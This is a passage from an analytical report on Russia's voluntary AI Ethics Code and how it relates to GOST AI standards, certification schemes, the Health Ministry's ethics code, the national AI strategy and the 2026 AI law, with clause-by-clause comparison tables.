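The Code could have influenced the standards even though they don't cite it, because engineers often take ideas from colleagues, conferences and earlier documents without recording the source. Given the ties that HSE and the Moscow centre have to the Code, it would be surprising if nobody at either institution had it in mind while working on a standard.

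The centre's experts were following both efforts. *On the issue of ethical aspects of the artificial intelligence systems implementation* (Sharova, Zinchenko, Akhmad and colleagues, 2021) discusses both the preparation of the Code and the work of TC 164's healthcare subcommittee. Its ethical principles, however, come from the WHO, whose list includes patient safety, transparency, accountability and equity. The experts therefore had a set of principles before they could use the finished Code, and the Code's later influence on them is hard to separate from the WHO's.

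Shared vocabulary has the same problem. Ignatiev's slides use the term "AI actors" for people who take part in creating and using AI, much as the Code does, but the OECD had already used the term in its 2019 principles on AI. The Code could also have influenced GOST standards indirectly, through SC 42. According to the 2019 slides, there were 52 Russian experts for work on SC 42's projects. One of them could have introduced an idea from the Code into an international text that Russia later adopted, though no example of this is known.

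A better way to detect hidden influence would be to look for features unique to the Code. For example, it addresses only intentional discrimination and puts the use of "strong" AI under state control. If a GOST contained such a feature, borrowing would be a reasonable explanation even without a citation. No such feature appears in the known descriptions of the standards discussed here. Influence through shared experts is plausible in healthcare, where a draft standard shares wording with a text that used the Code. For the standards adapted from ISO/IEC, such influence is mostly a guess, and the documented sources are enough to explain their content.

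### The comparison by clause

Clauses 1.4 and 1.5 have close matches in GOST standards, but the match for clause 2.1, on attention in proportion to risk, is narrower. Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 71737-2024* (2024) sets out how to manage risks when developing AI systems for healthcare, but it applies to medical devices and so is of little use to a bank or an employer. GOST R 72514-2026 has an appendix on using it with ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management. The appendix refers to that guidance by its international number rather than a Russian one, which suggests that no permanent Russian version existed when the institute prepared the text.

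The standards partly cover clause 3.1, on human supervision. PNST 843-2023 (Rosstandart, *ПНСТ 843-2023*, 2023) adapts ISO/IEC 38507:2022 and covers how an organisation's leadership should govern its use of AI, but clause 3.1 is mainly about a person who can stop a particular decision. GOST R 72484-2025 comes closer for medicine. It allows users to correct or challenge an AI system's result and give the patient their own recommendations, www1.ru (2026) reported. SC 42 also had a project on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, which it planned to publish in 2026. A Russian adaptation would fill much of the gap.

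No GOST standard has been found that corresponds to clause 2.9 of the Code, which concerns "strong" AI. GOST R 59276-2020, the standard on trust, explicitly excludes such AI from its scope.

| Clause of the Code | Closest standard | Source of the standard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 Non-discrimination | PNST 839-2023, on bias | ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021 | Same subject, other source |
| 1.5 Risks and humanitarian impact | GOST R 72514-2026, on impact assessment | ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Same subject, other source |
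| 2.1 Attention in proportion to risk | GOST R 71737-2024, for medical devices only | Not established; no known link to the Code | Partly covered |
| 2.9 "Strong" AI | None; GOST R 59276-2020 excludes it | None | Not covered |
| 3.1 Human supervision | PNST 843-2023, on governance; GOST R 72484-2025, for healthcare | ISO/IEC 38507:2022 for the first; not established for the second | Partly covered |

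## Who does what: the Code, the standards and the state?

People on both sides describe roughly the same division of roles, in which standards cover what testers can measure, the Code covers conduct that is harder to measure, and the state passes binding law where it sees a need. In practice the division is less clear. The state has written its own ethical principles, and the AI law of July 2026 makes an official check against "traditional values" a condition for supporting a model.

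### How the participants divide the work

The division of work between law, ethics and standards is older than the Code. In August 2020, more than a year before companies signed it, the government approved a concept for regulating AI and robotics up to 2024. *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) describes the concept as a plan for statutory, ethical and technical regulation. It called for more self-regulation and for a national system of standards and conformity assessment, according to *Правовое регулирование вопросов, связанных с применением технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2024), a summary of Russian AI rules. The concept also set out some ethical norms, such as human control over AI and a ban on unlawfully manipulating people's behaviour.

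Neznamov, the Commission's chairman in 2022, and his two Sberbank colleagues call the Russian model "hybrid". They place TC 164 under technical regulation and describe the Code as guidance for making AI trustworthy. They argue generally for flexible rules that balance innovation against public protection, but don't argue separately for keeping ethics voluntary. They contrast the Russian approach with the European Union's comprehensive AI Act.

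Yulia Kharitonova, a law professor at Moscow State University with no known role in the Code or TC 164, goes a little further. In *Принципы разработки технологий искусственного интеллекта и их правовое закрепление в России и за рубежом*, she considers it premature to fix principles for AI in legislation while the technology is growing so fast. This reason for waiting would weaken once that growth slowed.

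Developers do not seem to feel very constrained by regulation. Neznamov and colleagues cite surveys in which the share who saw it as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. These developers were judging fairly light rules, though, so we can't infer from the surveys how they would react to binding ethical requirements.

TC 164's chairman, Sergei Garbuk, treats standard-setting as a measurement task. He told HSE University that standard test methods and objective proof of conformity can remove the barriers to using AI where a wrong decision could endanger lives or cause serious damage. In March 2025 he presented a method for managing the quality of AI systems. According to the Russian Institute for Standardization (2025), the method should give representative estimates of a system's quality, so that people can decide whether the system is fit for its purpose in given operating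 conditions. The main results went into the standardisation programme for AI up to 2030.

### Ethics as a result of malfunction

Ignatiev's 2024 slides at Lomonosov Moscow State University include ethics in this view. One table sorts the risks of an AI system functioning incorrectly into four classes and lists whom each class concerns.

| Class of risk | People who create or use the system | Third parties |
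|---|---|---|
| 1. Threats to life, health and the environment | Consumers, developers and suppliers | Society and regulators |
| 2. Threats to information security | None | Society and state regulators |
| 3. Breaches of ethical and other "soft law" norms | None | Society at large |
| 4. Uncertain product qualities that do not affect safety | Consumers, developers and suppliers | None |

For ethical breaches, the concern is whether society will accept the creation and use of AI. Regulators are listed with society in the first two classes but not in this one, which fits the idea that ethics is voluntary.

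The classification leaves out systems that work as designed. For example, a landlord might buy a system that identifies tenants who will probably accept a rent increase without complaining. If it predicts well, it isn't malfunctioning and would score well on a quality test, but many people would still object to this use. The Code can at least address this case, because its fourth principle is that AI should serve purposes that benefit people.

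It is also odd that the table lists no ethical risk for users, since a person who follows a chatbot's advice can be manipulated just as a bystander can.

The table covers only risks from malfunction, so it is not a complete account of how TC 164's experts see ethics. In the same slides, Ignatiev also proposed human control over AI systems and a comprehensive assessment of their impact at every stage of their life cycle. The committee's preliminary standards on ethics and bias also cover more than malfunctions.

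### How the voluntary rules can gain force

Certification makes it easier to turn a voluntary GOST R into a requirement, because a customer can ask for a certificate without testing the system itself. Neznamov and colleagues reported in 2025 that Russia had no rules on compulsory certification of AI. However, Rosstandart had registered Intellimetrics, the country's first voluntary certification system for AI across industries, which is to test systems against TC 164's national standards.

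An Intellimetrics certificate should show that an algorithm performs as advertised and is usable in a particular operating environment. If a large customer such as a state bank accepted only certified systems, the voluntary standards would in effect bind every supplier that wanted its business. But the certificate would not show whether a system was ethical, so the landlord's system could still be certified.

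President Putin approved the national AI strategy in 2019 and amended it heavily in February 2024. The strategy includes plans for a certification system that would be voluntary for most organisations and compulsory for operators of critical information infrastructure, according to *Правовое регулирование вопросов, связанных с применением технологий искусственного интеллекта*. In Russian law such infrastructure includes important computer systems in energy, transport, banking and healthcare, so the requirement could apply to a large part of the economy. The 2025 account by Neznamov and colleagues suggests that the compulsory part did not yet exist by then.

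The Code allows products to be certified against it, but it is unclear whether anyone does this. Neznamov and colleagues describe Intellimetrics just before they discuss the Code, yet they mention no certification scheme for the Code. Neznamov would presumably know about one that the Commission ran or approved. But the article is a broad survey of Russian regulation, and a smaller private scheme could exist.

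The Code can also gain force through money, since those who provide support may take membership into account, although signatories cannot demand preference. The amended strategy sets a partial precedent by providing for requirements to introduce AI as a condition for receiving subsidies. A ministry could fairly easily add membership of the Code to such conditions.

### Joint testing with India

TC 164's white papers with RUSSOFT and the Chamber for Indo Russo Technology Collaboration show how the committee's experts work when ethics is on the agenda. The partners started in 2023, after signing a memorandum, and chose healthcare and agriculture as pilot industries. According to HSE University, the published report has five sections:

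1. the two countries' goals in conformity assessment
2. the tasks that AI can perform in the two industries
3. existing products on the Russian and Indian markets
4. relevant national and international standards
5. approaches to ethical regulation, both those that the two countries have agreed on and international ones

In the pilot project, the partners planned to develop testing metrics and quality requirements, including a comparison with a human operator, and then to write common Russian and Indian standards for testing particular applications. They also wanted to set up a joint laboratory and promote their methods in ISO/IEC and the International Telecommunication Union.

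In such a comparison, testers might give the same X-rays to a system that looks for pneumonia and to a group of radiologists, then count how many cases each misses and how many healthy patients each flags. The system could then be required to do no worse than the radiologists on either count. The result would not settle whether a hospital should inform patients that it uses AI, or who should answer for a missed case.

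Ethics has its own section in the report, but none of the planned metrics or standards that HSE describes is specifically about ethics. HSE's account also doesn't mention the Code, although both HSE and RUSSOFT have signed it.

### Healthcare: several sets of rules for one product

In December 2024 the Health Ministry introduced its own code of ethics for AI in healthcare. Outside specialists helped write it, and an interdepartmental working group on AI in medicine agreed to it, according to NovaMedica's *The Russian Ministry of Health has created a Code of Ethics* (2024). Its principles include limited autonomy for AI systems, patient safety and data confidentiality. By then, Russia had registered 38 medical products that use AI.

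A company that makes such a product already had the Alliance's Code and TC 164's healthcare standards to consider, and the Alliance added a medical code a few months later. Ordinary medical law also applies. According to Neznamov and colleagues, software that counts as a medical device needs state registration, which the federal health regulator has up to 50 working days to complete, not counting clinical tests.

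| Rules | Whom they bind | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of medical devices | Makers of software that counts as a medical device | The product cannot lawfully go on the market without registration |
| TC 164's standards | Nobody by default; companies that a law, contract or their own declaration ties to a standard | Depends on that law, contract or declaration |
| The Alliance's Code | Organisations that have signed it, though only as a voluntary commitment | Possible removal from the register of signatories |
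| The Health Ministry's code | Unclear | Unclear |

NovaMedica does not mention whom the ministry's code binds or whether there is a penalty for breaking it. The ministry's code may still influence hospitals more than the Alliance's Code does, because the ministry also makes the rules that hospitals and device makers must follow. A developer that wants to sell to public hospitals has good reason to consider the ministry's view of how much autonomy an AI system should have.

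The ministry could have told developers to sign the Alliance's Code, which would have left ethics to industry and measurement to TC 164. It wrote its own code instead, evidently because it wanted ethical rules for medicine that it had approved itself.

### What the national strategy assigns to ethics and standards

The amended strategy's principles for AI regulation overlap heavily with the Code. They include human rights, respect for people's autonomy, non-discrimination and a risk-based approach, according to *Правовое регулирование вопросов, связанных с применением технологий искусственного интеллекта*. Another principle forbids delegating "responsible moral choice" to AI systems, including any decision that could affect a person's life or health. A person or an organisation is always responsible for the consequences of an AI system's work.

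Clause 3.2 of the Code had used almost the same unusual phrase more than two years earlier. The phrase in the amendments may well come from there, though both texts could have taken it from an earlier document. If it came from the Code, a voluntary principle went into a presidential decree without first becoming a standard.

The strategy also calls for better ethical rules, their promotion abroad, and research on AI's social and ethical consequences, which officials are to take into account in their decisions. The state was already paying for some of this work. The *Паспорт федерального проекта "Искусственный интеллект"*, the federal AI project's plan for 2021–2024, provided for a yearly forum on AI ethics and research centres whose subjects included ethics.

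The strategy names the AI Alliance as one of the organisations that coordinate business. TC 164 takes part mainly through the standardisation programme, which the Ministry of Economic Development and Rosstandart approve. The December 2023 version of the 2021–2024 programme provided for 131 standards. Neznamov and colleagues list fourteen of its areas, from data and quality to road transport and construction. Ethics is not among them, so ethical standards have to fit under another heading, such as health or standards that apply across industries.

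### The AI law of 2026

Putin signed Russia's first law devoted to AI, Federal Law 243-FZ, on 26 July 2026. It covers only large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. Part of the law took effect on 1 September, and the developers' duties and the rules on labelling AI content take effect on 1 March 2027, according to Kurbanov and Mikheeva's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

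The law offers state support to two kinds of Russian models, "sovereign" and "national". For both, Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) lists three common conditions:

- Russian owners control the developer.
- Data centres in Russia store the data and process users' requests.
- The model has passed a check of its conformity with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

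Lawmakers chose a values test that the state controls, and the government will set the procedure for it. Membership of the Code is not among the conditions, so lawmakers did not use the Code's provision on support measures here.

The law firm Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) explains that developers of sovereign and national models may help draft ethical rules for the use of AI and prepare proposals on state policy. Firm.One gives Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT as examples of large foundation models, so two founders of the Alliance could benefit. It is not yet clear whether these "ethical rules" will be a new version of the Code or a separate document.

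The law firms' summaries mention no GOST standards. Developers of sovereign and national models must take security measures, set rules for operating the models and keep enough technical documentation for others to assess their safety. TC 164's standards could help with all three, and the government could refer to them in the secondary rules it still has to write. Kurbanov and Mikheeva reported that in August 2026 there were no specific penalties for breaking the law, and that a draft government resolution would make the Ministry of Digital Development the main regulator. Until now, the Ministry of Economic Development had been the closest partner of both the Alliance and TC 164.

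A broader bill from March 2026 would change the division of roles much more. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this bill as the original version of the July law and says lawmakers narrowed it after a presidential council on civil legislation criticized it. But in July Firm.One listed the bill as still in progress, and no later decision on it has been found.

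According to the law firm BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), the March bill would require developers to remove features that could lead to discrimination based on behaviour or personal characteristics. People could demand an explanation of an autonomous decision that affects their rights, and a review involving a human. State information systems and important critical infrastructure belonging to state bodies and state corporations could use only "trusted" models from a register. To enter the register, a model would have to meet security requirements and industry-specific quality requirements set by ministries, state corporations or the Bank of Russia.

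Those bodies could base their quality requirements on TC 164's standards, which would give the standards much more force. The Code would probably cover less, because it applies only to ethical matters that legislation does not yet regulate. Discrimination and human review of decisions are among its most concrete subjects, and the bill would regulate much of both.
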